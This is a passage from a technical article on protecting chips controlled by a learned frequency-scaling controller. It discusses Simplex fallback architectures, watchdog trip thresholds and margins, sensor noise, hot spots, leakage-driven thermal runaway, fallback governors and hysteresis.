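This hardware can stop the chip but can't slow it down. The module has three other thresholds per sensor, which alert software so it can reduce the load or the frequency, but they are inactive until a customer sets them. Lowering the frequency may also save less power than the cube law suggests. Li and Peng estimate that halving the clocks of the AM62A's cores and memory at 125 °C cuts power by 18%, from 5.1 W to 4.2 W, and that reducing the load on them from 80% to 20% cuts it by 39%. Leakage at that temperature probably explains much of the difference from the cube law, and the voltage may not fall with the clock.

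Texas Instruments turns the 123 °C reset on by default, but customers can change the thresholds or disable it. The thresholds and on/off settings are stored in the chip's registers, and Li and Peng read the thresholds from a Linux command line. If software with the same access can also write to those registers, a bug in it could disable a circuit that is otherwise independent of it. This is a realistic concern for a learned controller, because setting clock frequencies in Linux normally requires administrator rights. One precaution is to run the controller without those rights and have it send its choices to a small helper program that can only change the frequency.

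### System-Level Simplex

Early Simplex designs ran the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module as application software, according to *S3A* (2012), which extends Simplex to computer security. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that an operating-system fault could therefore crash the parts meant to keep the system safe.

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the safety-critical parts onto separate hardware. The advanced controller stayed on the microprocessor, while the baseline controller and decision module went onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job. These circuits don't compete with other programs for processor time, and they keep working if the operating system crashes.

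Bak and colleagues aimed to tolerate faults in the control software, the operating system, the software layers between them, and the microprocessor. Hardware designs can contain mistakes too, so they automated part of the design work. Their process builds and checks a formal description of the architecture, then generates the code that defines the circuits.

Bak and colleagues applied the design to a cardiac pacemaker and an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep balanced and that soon falls if control stops. In the pendulum tests, they deliberately introduced faults, and the system withstood faults in both the controller software and the operating system. For the pacemaker, they compared their design's safety guarantees with those of a previous-generation device. That comparison supports the argument for the architecture, but the pendulum tests are stronger evidence that the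 handover works in practice.

Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, applied the approach in an industrial case study and used model checking on the decision logic. A model checker is a program that explores the states a design can reach and checks whether any break a stated rule. Model checking suits a temperature watchdog well because the logic may need only two modes, normal and tripped, and a few conditions for moving between them. This arrangement does not require checking the neural network as thoroughly, which would be impossible for a large one.

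In earlier versions, the decision module monitored only the physical system, such as the pendulum's position, but in *S3A* it also monitors the state of the computer that runs the advanced controller. On a chip, adding a watchdog timer to the temperature limit would have a similar effect.

Researchers still use pendulums to test these designs with neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) uses a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm balances the pole. This task doesn't require a neural network, according to the paper, but the pole moves fast enough to show whether the safety architecture can respond in time. The illustrative chip heats up much more slowly than a pole falls, so a watchdog on separate hardware could be quite slow and still protect it.

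Moving the decision module to another chip separates only the computing. Both controllers still drive the same motor, and if they also use the same angle sensor, a stuck reading will give both of them the wrong angle.

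## At what temperature should the watchdog trip?

The watchdog should trip at the highest temperature that still leaves it time to act before the chip reaches its limit. A lower threshold also keeps the chip safe, but it interrupts the learned controller more often than necessary.

### The margin below the limit

The temperature proof used one figure for the difference between the sensor's reading and the hottest point on the chip. In practice that difference has two parts, since a sensor can be inaccurate and can also sit some distance from the hottest point. The protected part may also keep warming for a while after the power drops. With these included, the trip temperature θ must satisfy

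θ ≤ L − e − g − rD − h

As in the proof, L is the limit and r is the fastest heating rate, but e now covers only the sensor's own error. The gap g is the most by which the hottest point can exceed the temperature at the sensor. D is the total delay between the chip crossing the threshold and the fallback taking charge, and h is any temperature rise after that.

For the illustrative chip, with a limit of 95 °C and invented figures for the sensor and the delay, the sum looks like this:

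| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Limit, L | 95 °C |
| Sensor error, e | 1 °C |
| Gap to the hottest point, g | 2 °C |
| Heating during the delay, rD | 3.75 °C/s × 0.2 s = 0.75 °C |
| Rise after the power drops, h | 0 °C |
| Highest safe trip temperature, θ | 91.25 °C |

The rate of 3.75 °C per second assumes that no heat escapes. With air at 25 °C and the learned controller drawing 15 W, the actual rate at temperature T is (100 − T)/20 °C per second. At 65 °C, one of ZeroDVFS's two thresholds, the chip warms by 1.75 °C per second, so a delay of 0.2 seconds adds only 0.35 °C.

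Longer delays let the temperature rise much further. If the monitoring process stalls just as the chip reaches 65 °C, the chip will be at 100 − 35e^(−10/20), or about 79 °C, ten seconds later. It passes 95 °C after 39 seconds and, if the process never recovers, settles at 100 °C. Lowering the threshold to 40 °C helps little, because the chip then takes 50 seconds to reach 95 °C, only 11 seconds longer. A margin can cover a delay only if the delay has an upper bound, so a watchdog that might hang permanently needs a watchdog timer or a hardware cut-off as a backup.

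If the designer does know the longest possible stall, the heating curve gives a better threshold than the straight-line product rD. The chip stays within its limit for D seconds if it starts no higher than

T∞ − (T∞ − L)e^(D/τ)

For a ten-second stall, the threshold is about 92 °C before subtracting e and g. The straight-line bound would subtract 37.5 °C from the limit. But the curve depends on air temperature. When the air is 45 °C, T∞ rises to 120 °C and the same stall requires a threshold of about 79 °C. The straight-line bound is the better choice for a fast watchdog because it doesn't depend on air temperature and lowers the threshold very little.

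### What the delay consists of

*Dynamic Thermal Management for High-Performance Microprocessors* (Brooks and Martonosi, 2001) gave an early analysis of these delays. It distinguishes the trigger, the level at which the chip starts to respond, from a higher emergency level, which shows whether the response came in time. The trigger is followed by an initiation delay, for instance while the operating system handles an interrupt, and then by a response delay while the clock and voltage change. D includes both delays, plus the wait for the next reading.

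In the simulated 600 MHz processor, the interrupt took 250 clock cycles, or about 0.4 microseconds. Changing the frequency took 10 microseconds and changing the voltage took 20. ZeroDVFS's daemon can wait 100 milliseconds for its next reading, so the sampling period accounts for nearly all of the delay in such a system, and faster switching would make no noticeable difference.

Brooks and Martonosi had no thermal model for their 2001 study, so they used the chip's average power over the last 10,000 cycles as a stand-in for temperature, with the trigger at 24 W and the emergency level at 25 W. That window lasts 17 microseconds, too short for a burst of power to warm a chip by much. *Temperature-Aware Microarchitecture* (Skadron, Stan and colleagues, 2004) showed that even much longer averages of power are an unreliable guide to temperature. The 2001 results are therefore more useful for estimating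 how much a thermal response slows the chip than for setting a margin in degrees.

Maity, Ghose and colleagues (2021), in *Thermal-aware Adaptive Platform Management for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems*, measured a 5 °C overshoot on an Odroid-XU4, a small single-board computer. Its operating system cuts the processor clock from 2 GHz to 0.9 GHz at 90 °C, but the chip still peaked at 95 °C. The paper doesn't separate the causes of the overshoot. If 90 °C were the true limit, the watchdog would have to trip at about 85 °C for that workload, and perhaps lower for a heavier one.

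A temperature rise after the power drops matters most when the limit protects something other than the silicon. Suppose the silicon accounts for 0.5 of the illustrative chip's 4 J/°C and is 10 °C hotter than the package around it. When the power drops, the silicon's extra 5 joules spread through the silicon and package, warming the package by up to 1.25 °C. A limit on the package temperature would need an h of 1.25 °C to allow for this.

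### Hot spots that form between readings

The one-lump model smooths out hot spots, so Skadron and colleagues divided a simulated processor into blocks, each with its own heat capacity and thermal resistance to the copper plate against the processor. The integer arithmetic block has a heat capacity of 0.024 J/°C and a resistance of 0.42 °C/W, which gives a time constant of about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than two minutes for the heat sink.

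If that block suddenly draws another 5 W, it starts to warm at about 200 °C per second and levels off within 50 milliseconds, about 2 °C hotter than before. A watchdog that takes a reading every 100 milliseconds can miss the entire rise. The illustrative chip, with all its heat capacity in one lump, warms by less than 0.4 °C in the same 100 milliseconds.

It is better to include the full local rise of 2 °C in the gap g and use the slower rate of the rest of the chip for r. Multiplying 200 °C per second by the sampling period would give a margin of 20 °C, about ten times too much. Skadron and colleagues likewise allowed a fixed 2 °C for the distance between a sensor and a hot spot, plus 1 °C for sensor error. Subtracting both from their limit of 85 °C gives 82 °C, and they set the trigger slightly lower, at 81.8 °C.

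Newer chips concentrate more power in less area, so 2 °C may be far too little. In *HotGauge*, Hankin, Werner and colleagues (2021) simulated a processor made with 7-nanometre technology and found that the first hot spot appeared after only 0.2 milliseconds, though the time varied up to a hundredfold between programs. In *Utilizing the HotGuage Framework for Hotspot Behavior Analysis*, Werner, Amiraski and colleagues (2022) warn that such a spot can become dangerous before its heat reaches a sensor.

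In *Boreas* (2023), the same group, Amiraski, Werner and colleagues, simulated 27 standard test programs on a 7-nanometre desktop processor to work out what this means for a threshold. They counted an evenly hot chip as in danger at 115 °C, but a spot 40 °C hotter than its surroundings as in danger at 80 °C, because sharp temperature differences can upset signal timing. So the limit L isn't a single temperature either.

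For each program and clock speed, a safe threshold has to be below the lowest sensor reading at which danger occurred. Across the four best sensor positions, that reading varied by at least 13 °C for every program at one or more clock speeds, and by as much as 37 °C for one program. Moving the sensor can therefore matter more than all the other terms in the margin combined.

If the sensor delay is too long, there can be no safe threshold at a given clock frequency. With a delay of 180 microseconds, the program gromacs could run at 4.75 GHz until the sensor showed 70 °C. With a delay of 960 microseconds, it could never safely run above 4.25 GHz, even if the chip started at room temperature, because a hot spot could form before the reading arrived. A software watchdog that samples every 100 milliseconds is about a hundred times slower than the 960-microsecond sensor.

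In such cases the designer has to restrict what the learned controller can request, or rely on faster protection inside the chip. A cap on clock speed reduces both g and r because it limits how much power any one block can draw. At 3.75 GHz, all 27 programs were safe without temperature monitoring. But these simulations represent a desktop processor at its most aggressive settings. An embedded chip running near 2 GHz probably has milder hot spots, though usually only its manufacturer can say how much milder.

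### What a low threshold costs

The threshold also has a lower bound. Suppose the learned controller works correctly and draws 9 W on average, so the illustrative chip settles at 70 °C, far below its limit. A watchdog set to 65 °C would still trip 36 seconds after a start at 40 °C, and would keep tripping until the work ended. To avoid this, the threshold must exceed the normal working temperature by at least the sensor error, so here it must be at least 71 °C.

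That leaves a wide range for the threshold, from 71 °C to 91.25 °C. But in air at 45 °C, the same workload heats the chip to 90 °C, and the range narrows to 0.25 °C. In hotter air, no threshold is both safe and free of needless trips, so the chip needs better cooling or a lighter workload.

Brooks and Martonosi measured how much programs slowed down at different trigger levels, assuming an idealised response with no initiation delay. Their chip could draw up to 50 W. With the trigger at 20 W, the most demanding program ran 27% slower, while triggers above 30 W slowed most programs very little. When they included realistic delays, more than 70% of the time lost to frequency scaling came from interrupts and clock changes rather than from running at a lower speed, so frequent trips slow programs considerably even when each is brief.

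A low threshold can't make up for a weak response either. Brooks and Martonosi also tried cutting the clock by only 10%. For their most demanding program, triggers from 20 to 24 W kept the clock reduced the whole time, but this didn't prevent any of the emergencies.

A single threshold also has to be safe for the worst program that might run. Amiraski and colleagues found a set of thresholds that was safe for all the programs they used to choose it, then raised it by 5 °C. Gromacs developed a dangerous hot spot after about a millisecond, but another program, gamess, was safe even with an increase of 10 °C. The common thresholds that kept gromacs safe therefore made gamess run more slowly than necessary.

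Differences between chips have a similar effect. Roy and colleagues simulated a rule that stopped using a robot's largest vision model at 88 °C, on a chip that throttles at 90 °C. In their main simulations, the rule prevented throttling completely. A chip with 20% more thermal resistance, in air at 55 °C, throttled for up to 29% of the mission. With the largest model running nonstop, that chip would warm at about 0.9 °C per second at 88 °C, compared with 0.57 °C per second for the original. The rule also kept each choice for a second, and the sensor noise had a standard deviation of 1 °C, so a 2 °C margin was small.

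### Staged thresholds

Many systems use several thresholds, each triggering a stronger response than the last, as the TX2 does with throttling and shutdown. On edge chips like the TX2, the processor, graphics chip, memory and package each have their own set of trip points, according to *ThermE* (2026).

Suppose the illustrative chip has a first stage at 85 °C that caps power at 12 W, and a second at 91 °C that hands control to the 3 W fallback. In air at 25 °C, 12 W holds the chip at 85 °C, so it never reaches the second stage. In air at 35 °C, the chip keeps warming towards 95 °C, but takes about 18 seconds to get from 85 to 91 °C. The learned controller could use that time to save its work or choose a lower setting. The safety argument depends only on the second stage, so a badly chosen first stage only reduces performance.

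The gap between the stages' trip temperatures needs to be larger than the sensor noise plus the warming during the first stage's delay. Otherwise, both stages can fire almost together, before the mild response has time to work.

The evidence for gradual responses is mixed. Maity and colleagues compared the Odroid's abrupt throttling with a program that lowered the clock in steps of 0.2 GHz from 88 °C. The stepped version peaked at 88 °C, and the abrupt one took 12% longer to finish. But Skadron and colleagues found that a design with two voltage levels performed within 0.4% of one with many. The results probably differ because the Odroid made a deeper cut. Its throttling reduced the clock by more than half, whereas the lower voltage in Skadron's design was 85% of the normal one.

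### Triggers on the rate of rise

A watchdog can also act on how fast the temperature is rising. The estimated time left before the chip reaches its limit is (L − T) divided by the current heating rate. At 65 °C the illustrative chip is 30 °C below its limit and warming by 1.75 °C per second, so the estimate is 17 seconds. It would actually take 39 seconds, because heating slows as the chip nears its settling temperature. As long as the power stays constant, the estimate is too short, which is safe. If the learned controller raises the power just after the measurement, the estimate can be too long, so a rate trigger should only be used alongside a fixed threshold.

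Noise is the main practical difficulty. If each reading has a random error of about 0.58 °C, the rate calculated from two readings 0.1 seconds apart has an error of about 8 °C per second, nearly five times the rate being measured. Taking the readings five seconds apart reduces the error to about 0.16 °C per second, but a fast rise may be over before the second reading.

Lezcano (2024), in *Time based thermal governor*, proposed a predictive governor for Linux. The existing step-wise governor increases cooling by one step when the temperature is rising and reduces it by one step when the temperature is falling, so how far it overshoots depends on how often it checks the temperature. Lezcano would measure how fast the chip heats or cools at each step and use that to predict when it will reach the limit. In the slides, Lezcano describes the idea as entirely theoretical.

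Roy and colleagues predict the temperature five seconds ahead from the current temperature and the chip's known resistance and time constant, which avoids calculating a rate from noisy readings. Their forecast prevented throttling on every simulated chip when they supplied that chip's own parameters, but they didn't retune the 88 °C threshold for comparison. On the original chip, a fixed threshold did as well when it was chosen for the conditions, at between 86 and 87 °C in 45 °C air and at 85 °C in 55 °C air.

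### Noise and confirmation

Engineers can base the safety allowance on a sensor's measured noise. Marasini and Zhou (2026), in *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS*, did this on a Raspberry Pi 5 and got the 0.58 °C used above. They also set a rate trigger at 0.5 °C per second, 6.6 times the noise in their smoothed rate, and it never fired in their normal runs.

Suppose a chip normally runs three standard deviations of sensor noise, or about 1.7 °C, below its threshold. If the noise follows a bell curve, about one reading in 740 will cross the threshold by chance. At ten readings a second, the watchdog will trip falsely about once a minute. Requiring three high readings in a row reduces false trips to less than one a year, provided that the errors are independent.

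If the watchdog needs n readings to trip instead of one, the delay D becomes nΔ + a, where Δ is the time between readings and a is the time the handover takes. For the illustrative chip, where Δ and a are both 0.1 seconds, requiring three readings raises D from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and lowers the highest safe threshold from 91.25 to 90.5 °C. That reduction matters little for a chip that warms slowly, but a watchdog this slow would be useless against a hot spot that forms in a millisecond.

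Averaging involves the same trade-off. Skadron and colleagues assumed that each reading could be wrong by 2 °C and averaged ten of them. Dividing by √10 reduces the error to 0.63 °C, and they added 0.4 °C for temperature changes during the averaging, giving about 1 °C. The 0.4 °C is enough only if all ten readings fit into about 120 microseconds, but they give the sensor's sampling period as 10 milliseconds. The square-root rule also describes the typical size of random errors, not the maximum. All ten readings can be too low at once, so 1 °C isn't the strict bound the proof requires.

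Even so, better sensors are worth having. In the same simulations, sensor error accounted for up to 67% of the slowdown from thermal management, because it caused false trips and required a lower threshold. Skadron and colleagues limited needless switching by filtering the readings before raising the voltage again, but not before lowering it, since a chip that is too hot has to slow down at once.

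## What should take over after a trip?

The fallback controller has to cool the chip whatever program is running and however hot the chip was at the trip. It should therefore be judged by the most power it can let the chip draw, not the power the chip usually draws under it. For the illustrative chip, with a limit of 95 °C and air at 25 °C, that maximum has to stay below 14 W. A rule that normally holds the chip to 5 W but can let it draw 15 W fails this test, however long engineers have relied on it.

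| Fallback | Is it certain to cool the chip? | What the machine loses |
|---|---|---|
| *Ondemand* governor | No, because it requests top speed under heavy load | Little |
| Thermal governor | Only if the kernel is running and the chip's lowest setting is cool enough | As much speed as the heat requires |
| Minimum frequency, or the *powersave* governor | Only if power at that frequency is low enough, leakage included | Most of its speed |
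| Clock gating (stopping the clock) | Yes, unless leakage alone can overheat the chip | All computing on the stopped part, until the clock restarts |
| Shutdown | Yes, if the power switch works | All computing, and any unsaved work |

### Why *ondemand* is not a thermal safeguard

*Ondemand* sets the frequency based only on the processor's load. A chip that has just overheated has usually been doing heavy work, and that work is still unfinished after the trip, so *ondemand* would run the chip at full speed. The illustrative chip would draw 15 W again and settle at 100 °C, as it did under the learned controller.

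Load is also a poor measure of how much speed a program can use. Pivezhandi and colleagues point out that "busy" time includes stalls, when the processor waits for memory or recovers from wrongly predicting what to execute next. Stalls can take up more than half of a program's running time, so *ondemand* may choose a high clock speed that adds heat but little performance. The newer *schedutil* governor is no safer. According to Wysocki, it requests the highest permitted frequency whenever a real-time task triggers its calculation, and ZeroDVFS's experiments ran at real-time priority.

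When its predictions are too uncertain, ZeroDVFS leaves the decision to the *ondemand* governor. This is a reasonable response to an unreliable forecast, since *ondemand* needs no forecast and decides in under a millisecond. But Pivezhandi and colleagues also describe the fallback as a way "to prevent thermal damage", which *ondemand* can't do.

The cap at half the maximum frequency is the main protection in that early period, but it works only if it also applies to *ondemand*. Setting it as the kernel's upper frequency limit would work, because *ondemand* stays within that limit. If the cap only removed the faster options from the learned controller's list, the board could still jump from half speed to full speed when the model was least reliable, leaving only the watchdog and the chip's built-in limits to stop it overheating.

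### Making sure that the minimum is the minimum

A fixed minimum frequency is a better fallback because no workload can raise it. ZeroDVFS's daemon switches to one at 60 °C and to *powersave* at 65 °C. On Linux, though, either switch can fail silently.

*Powersave* requests the lowest frequency that the current limits allow, which may not be the lowest the hardware offers. In phone experiments, Zhang and colleagues held a component at one frequency by setting its lower and upper limits to the same value. If a learned controller set frequencies this way, switching to *powersave* would not change the frequency. The kernel doesn't allow the upper limit to be below the lower one, so the fallback has to reduce the lower limit first.

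Software can also request an exact frequency through the scaling_setspeed file, but this works only under the *userspace* governor. If *ondemand* is active when the trip occurs, a daemon that writes to the file will change nothing. On Intel chips, the intel_pstate driver has an algorithm that is also called *powersave* but raises the clock speed with load. A fallback should therefore read the frequency back after setting it.

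The minimum clock frequency also differs between boards. It is 17% of the maximum on the Jetson TX2 but 38% on the Orin NX (729 MHz out of 1,907), so a fallback that cools one board needs a separate check on the other.

Slowing the main processor does not necessarily slow the rest of the chip. When Zhang and colleagues held a phone's main processor at its minimum of 500 MHz while it ran the Llama-2 language model, the graphics governor still kept the graphics processor at 471 MHz most of the time, more than half its top speed. If most of the heat comes from the graphics processor, the fallback has to limit that too.

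### Where the temperature settles when leakage grows

Even at a fixed frequency, a chip's power isn't constant, because a hotter chip leaks more current. Bhat, Gumussoy and Ogras (2017), in *Power-Temperature Stability and Safety Analysis for Multiprocessor Systems*, worked out what this does to the settling temperature. They split the power into two parts:

P = P_C + Vκ₁T²e^(κ₂/T)

P_C doesn't depend on temperature and is mostly switching power, which the clock speed and voltage determine. The second term is leakage, where V is the supply voltage, T is the temperature in kelvin, and κ₁ (positive) and κ₂ (negative) are constants set by the manufacturing technology.

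In their thermal model, the chip keeps a fraction a of its temperature from one time step to the next and gains b degrees for every watt. The temperature stops changing when T = aT + bP. Substituting the formula for P gives

(1 − a)T − bP_C = bVκ₁T²e^(κ₂/T)

A temperature that solves this equation is a fixed point. Plotted against T, the left side is a straight line and the right side is a curve that keeps getting steeper. They cross twice or not at all, except in the borderline case where they just touch.

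If the line and the curve cross twice, the lower crossing is stable. Below it, the chip produces more heat than it sheds, and between the two crossings it sheds more than it produces, so the temperature moves to the lower crossing from either side. Above the upper crossing, leakage heats the chip faster than the heat can escape, and the temperature keeps climbing, which is called thermal runaway. If the line and the curve never cross, thermal runaway occurs from any starting temperature.

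To put numbers on this, suppose the illustrative chip leaks 0.5 W at 25 °C and that its leakage doubles with every further 25 °C. (This rule is simpler than the formula above, and the figures are invented.) At 100 °C the chip leaks 4 W, so its worst case of 15 W consists of 11 W of switching power and 4 W of leakage. It then settles at these temperatures:

| Switching power | Air at 25 °C | Air at 45 °C |
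|---|---|---|
| 2.2 W (fallback) | 40 °C | 63 °C |
| 8 W | 75 °C | 117 °C |
| 11 W (top speed) | 100 °C | Runaway |

At 8 W, raising the air temperature by 20 °C makes the chip 42 °C hotter, which takes it from a safe temperature to far above its limit. At 11 W in the warmer air, the chip has no fixed point. The simple model predicted 120 °C for that case because it assumed a constant total power of 15 W.

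If a chip's temperature is uniform, the designer can test a fallback by checking that, at the temperature limit, heat escapes faster than the chip produces it, including leakage at that temperature. The limit then lies between the two fixed points, and the chip cools towards the lower one. At 95 °C the illustrative chip leaks about 3.5 W, so the fallback can use up to 10.5 W of switching power when the air is at 25 °C, but only 6.5 W when it is at 45 °C. Bhat and colleagues derive a formula that software can use to calculate this maximum safe power while the chip runs.

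They also measured the effect on an Odroid-XU3, a small board with a phone processor. When they increased the chip's activity, its power rose at once from just over 0.2 W to 0.9 W. They then held the activity constant, but leakage raised the power by a third, to 1.2 W, as the chip warmed, and the temperature settled at 69 °C. A second run with more activity settled at 2.6 W and 93 °C, which is stable but above the temperature where the board starts throttling. Across their test programs, the equation predicted the settling temperature with an average error of 2.6% and a maximum of 6.2%.

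*Analysis and Control of Power-Temperature Dynamics in Heterogeneous Multiprocessors* (Bhat, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2020) extends the method to chips with several hot spots that warm one another. Its controller predicts the temperature at which each hot spot will settle and, if that is too high, slows only the program responsible. This is a good way to avoid a trip because the other programs keep their speed. It is less suitable as the fallback after a trip because it needs accurate power measurements and fitted constants, and it must identify the right program. A fixed low frequency needs none of these.

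### A lowest setting that was still too hot

Marasini and Zhou ran into a similar problem on a Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan, which they kept busy with an image-recognition model. Their scheduler could cap the *ondemand* governor at 2,400, 1,800 or 1,500 MHz. In a room at about 23 °C, the lowest cap held the chip at 73.4 °C, more than 11 °C below the 85 °C at which the board throttles itself. They also tried warmer air, with only one run for each warmer condition:

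| Air temperature | Control | Peak chip temperature | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 °C | Scheduler | 79 °C | 11.8 |
| 27 °C | Scheduler | About 89 °C | 10.9 |
| 31 °C | Scheduler | About 89 °C | 9.6 |
| 31 °C | Fixed cap of 1,800 MHz | About 88 °C | 11.1 |

The board's own throttling activated in all three warmer runs. A linear model, in which the chip warms by as much as the air does, had predicted a chip temperature of 81 °C for the lowest cap in 31 °C air. Marasini and Zhou attribute the difference to leakage.

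That is plausible, but the runs don't establish it. The scheduler's peak was the same at 27 °C and 31 °C, and its frame rate at 31 °C was lower than the 10.8 that the lowest cap delivers alone. By then, the board's throttling was probably determining the temperature, rather than leakage. It is also odd that the board processed more frames under the fixed 1,800 MHz cap than under the scheduler without getting any hotter. Repeated runs with power measurements would help settle the question.

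Whatever the cause, a setting that seemed to have a wide margin at 23 °C was inadequate at 27 °C, an ordinary indoor temperature in summer. The lowest cap was still 62.5% of the top speed, so a lower cap might have worked. A designer should test the fallback in the hottest air the product will be used in, with the heaviest workload, until the temperature stops rising.

### Thermal governors

A thermal governor adjusts to warm air by itself, because it takes temperature as its input. The power allocator in Linux starts work at one temperature, the switch-on point, and steers towards a higher one, the desired temperature. The Linux kernel documentation gives its rule for the power budget:

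P_max = k_p × e + k_i × (sum of past errors) + k_d × (change in error) + sustainable power

The error e is the desired temperature minus the current one. The sustainable power is an estimate of what the device can dissipate at the desired temperature, typically about 2 W for a phone with a 4-inch screen. With the default settings, the first and last terms allow three times the sustainable power at the switch-on point and exactly the sustainable power at the desired temperature. Above that temperature, the budget keeps falling.

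Suppose the illustrative chip has a switch-on point of 70 °C, a desired temperature of 85 °C and a sustainable power of 12 W. In air at 25 °C, it can draw its full 15 W until it reaches about 83 °C, and it settles at 85 °C with 12 W. In air at 45 °C, 12 W heats the chip past 85 °C. The governor then cuts the budget by 0.8 W for each degree above 85 °C, and the temperature levels off at 89 °C with 8.8 W. The sum of past errors then slowly brings it back to 85 °C, so the governor corrects for the warmer air without needing to measure it.

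This makes a thermal governor a good first stage, and it slows the chip much less than a fixed minimum would. But it can't reduce power below what the lowest available setting draws. If it calculates a budget of 2 W and that setting draws 5 W, the chip draws 5 W, so the lowest setting needs the same check as it does for the simpler fallbacks. The governor also has to run at regular intervals, and it works poorly if a driver calls it too often.

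### Stopping the clock or cutting the power

Stopping a core's clock removes its switching power but not its leakage. Linaro's *Force Idle When a CPU Is Overheating*, from a group that develops Linux for Arm chips, compares three depths of idling. Clock gating stops the clock and leaves the voltage on, which saves the least power but lets the core restart fastest. Retention also lowers the voltage to the minimum that preserves the core's contents. A full power-down cuts the voltage to zero and saves the most power, but the kernel then practically has to boot the core again.

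With its clock stopped, the illustrative chip would cool from any temperature below about 172 °C, so clock gating is normally enough. But if the heat sink came loose and raised the thermal resistance from 5 °C/W to more than about 27 °C/W, leakage alone would cause runaway. The Linux kernel document *CPU Idle Cooling* describes this case, in which the silicon keeps heating up even after clock gating has cut its activity to the minimum. The only remedy it gives is to power the component down.

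A power cut works even if the designer has misjudged the leakage, the air temperature or the heat sink, which is a strong argument for using one to back up every gentler fallback.

### A fallback that is too slow

A fallback can also fail by being slower than the machine can tolerate. Ordinary governors on phones can quickly become that slow through a "downward spiral", in which the processor and graphics governors keep lowering each other's clocks. Zhang and colleagues held a phone's graphics chip at its top speed of 848 MHz for 250 milliseconds while the phone ran a language model, then returned control to the chip's own governor. Within 90 milliseconds the graphics chip had dropped to 510 MHz. The main processor dropped from 1,277 to 1,106 MHz soon afterwards, and then the graphics chip slowed further. The graphics chip was at its minimum of 151 MHz by 821 milliseconds, and the processor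 was at its minimum of 500 MHz by 935 milliseconds.

Heat did not contribute to this. The governors respond only to how busy each component is, and lowering the processor's frequency from 2,850 to 500 MHz alone reduced the graphics chip's utilisation from 70.9% to 52.9%. In one test, with a prompt of 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and a reply of 256, the phone took 115 seconds under its default governors and 42.5 seconds with the best fixed combination of frequencies, which used no more energy.

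The spiral doesn't push a phone past its temperature limit, since low clock speeds keep it cool. But other work, such as processing a long prompt, keeps the graphics chip busy enough that its governor holds a high speed. A designer who falls back on the default governors therefore can't predict how fast the phone will run. A fallback that fixes both frequencies avoids this uncertainty.

The fixed speed should depend on the work that has to continue. In the earlier example, a motor needed a new command every 30 milliseconds, and each command took 20 milliseconds to calculate at full speed. The fallback therefore has to run at two-thirds of full speed or more. At 17% of full speed, the TX2's minimum, each command would take nearly 120 milliseconds. At two-thirds speed, by the cube law, the illustrative chip's switching power falls from 11 W to about 3.3 W. The chip then settles at about 46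 °C in 25 °C air and 70 °C in 45 °C air, both well below its limit.

If no speed is both fast enough and cool enough, the fallback can drop all work except what the machine needs to stay safe. Pivezhandi and colleagues instead rule out using ZeroDVFS in brake controllers, medical devices or avionics, because it doesn't guarantee that any task will finish on time.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

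Before choosing a fallback, the designer has to know which state is safe for the whole machine, which may not be the safest state for the chip. A phone or desktop computer can switch off safely because the owner loses some work at most, but a drone falls if its flight computer switches off.

NVIDIA's vehicle software, DRIVE OS, gives the vehicle priority over the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown*, its normal configuration prevents Orin and Thor chips from shutting down automatically when they exceed their temperature limits, and only notifies a component called the Hardware Safety Manager. A car maker can restore automatic shutdown by removing one property from a configuration file and rebuilding it. A chip that exceeds its limit then signals a separate power-management chip, which cuts the power immediately. The example limits in NVIDIA's *Configuring Thermal Shutdown* are 125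 °C for Orin and 115 °C for Thor.

The guide doesn't explain the default, but it was probably chosen because suddenly losing the driving computer could cause a crash. A car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in ten seconds. In that time, an overheating computer might still bring the car to a safe stop or hand over to a second computer.

But the car then loses the automatic cut-off that would have protected the chip whatever the software did. Once the notification goes out, the chip's temperature depends on what response the car maker has arranged and how quickly it happens. NVIDIA's safety builds don't support hardware throttling either, so in a safety build with shutdown disabled, neither hardware mechanism would slow or stop the chip.

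Leaving the power on also doesn't guarantee a working computer, because a chip above its limit can make errors or fail outright. The setting gives the car more time, which helps only if the car can use it. A car with a second computer could transfer control and then shut the hot chip down, which would protect both the passengers and the chip. A car with no second computer and no way of stopping safely would keep driving on a chip that might fail at any moment.

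## When may the learned controller be switched back on?

The watchdog can return control to the learned controller once the chip is cool enough that the controller won't immediately trip the watchdog again. Whether it should do so also depends on why the watchdog tripped, which can't be determined from the temperature.

### Chattering

The temperature proof lets the learned controller resume as soon as a reading is below the trip temperature. Suppose the illustrative chip's watchdog trips at 65 °C, takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and follows that rule exactly, while the learned controller always requests 15 W. Near 65 °C the chip warms by 1.75 °C per second under the learned controller and cools by 1.25 °C per second under the fallback. It therefore crosses the threshold every one or two readings, and the watchdog trips about four times a second.

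This rapid switching is called chattering. The chip stays safe, but it spends much of its time changing clock speed, and the learned controller never runs for long. ZeroDVFS takes 358 ms to make one decision, so it would usually be switched off before finishing one. Sensor noise can cause chattering even when the chip's temperature is steady, if that temperature is close to the threshold.

### The hysteresis band

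The usual remedy is for the watchdog to return control only when the temperature falls below a second threshold, the re-enable temperature, which is lower than the trip temperature. The gap between the two is the hysteresis band. Texas Instruments' hardware reset stops the chip at 123 °C and restarts it below 105 °C, a band of 18 °C.

ZeroDVFS's upper trip temperature is 65 °C and its re-enable temperature is 50 °C. On the illustrative chip, the fallback pulls the temperature towards 40 °C and the worst policy pushes it towards 100 °C, so the two halves of each cycle last

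cooling: 20 × ln((65 − 40)/(50 − 40)) = 18.3 seconds

reheating: 20 × ln((100 − 50)/(100 − 65)) = 7.1 seconds

The worst policy therefore holds control 28% of the time and trips the watchdog about 141 times an hour. Other re-enable temperatures give different results for the same policy:

| Re-enable temperature | Cooling | Reheating | Trips per hour | Learned controller's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
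| 64 °C | 0.8 s | 0.6 s | 2,609 | 41% |
| 60 °C | 4.5 s | 2.7 s | 505 | 37% |
| 50 °C | 18.3 s | 7.1 s | 141 | 28% |
| 45 °C | 32.2 s | 9.0 s | 87 | 22% |
| 41 °C | 64.4 s | 10.4 s | 48 | 14% |

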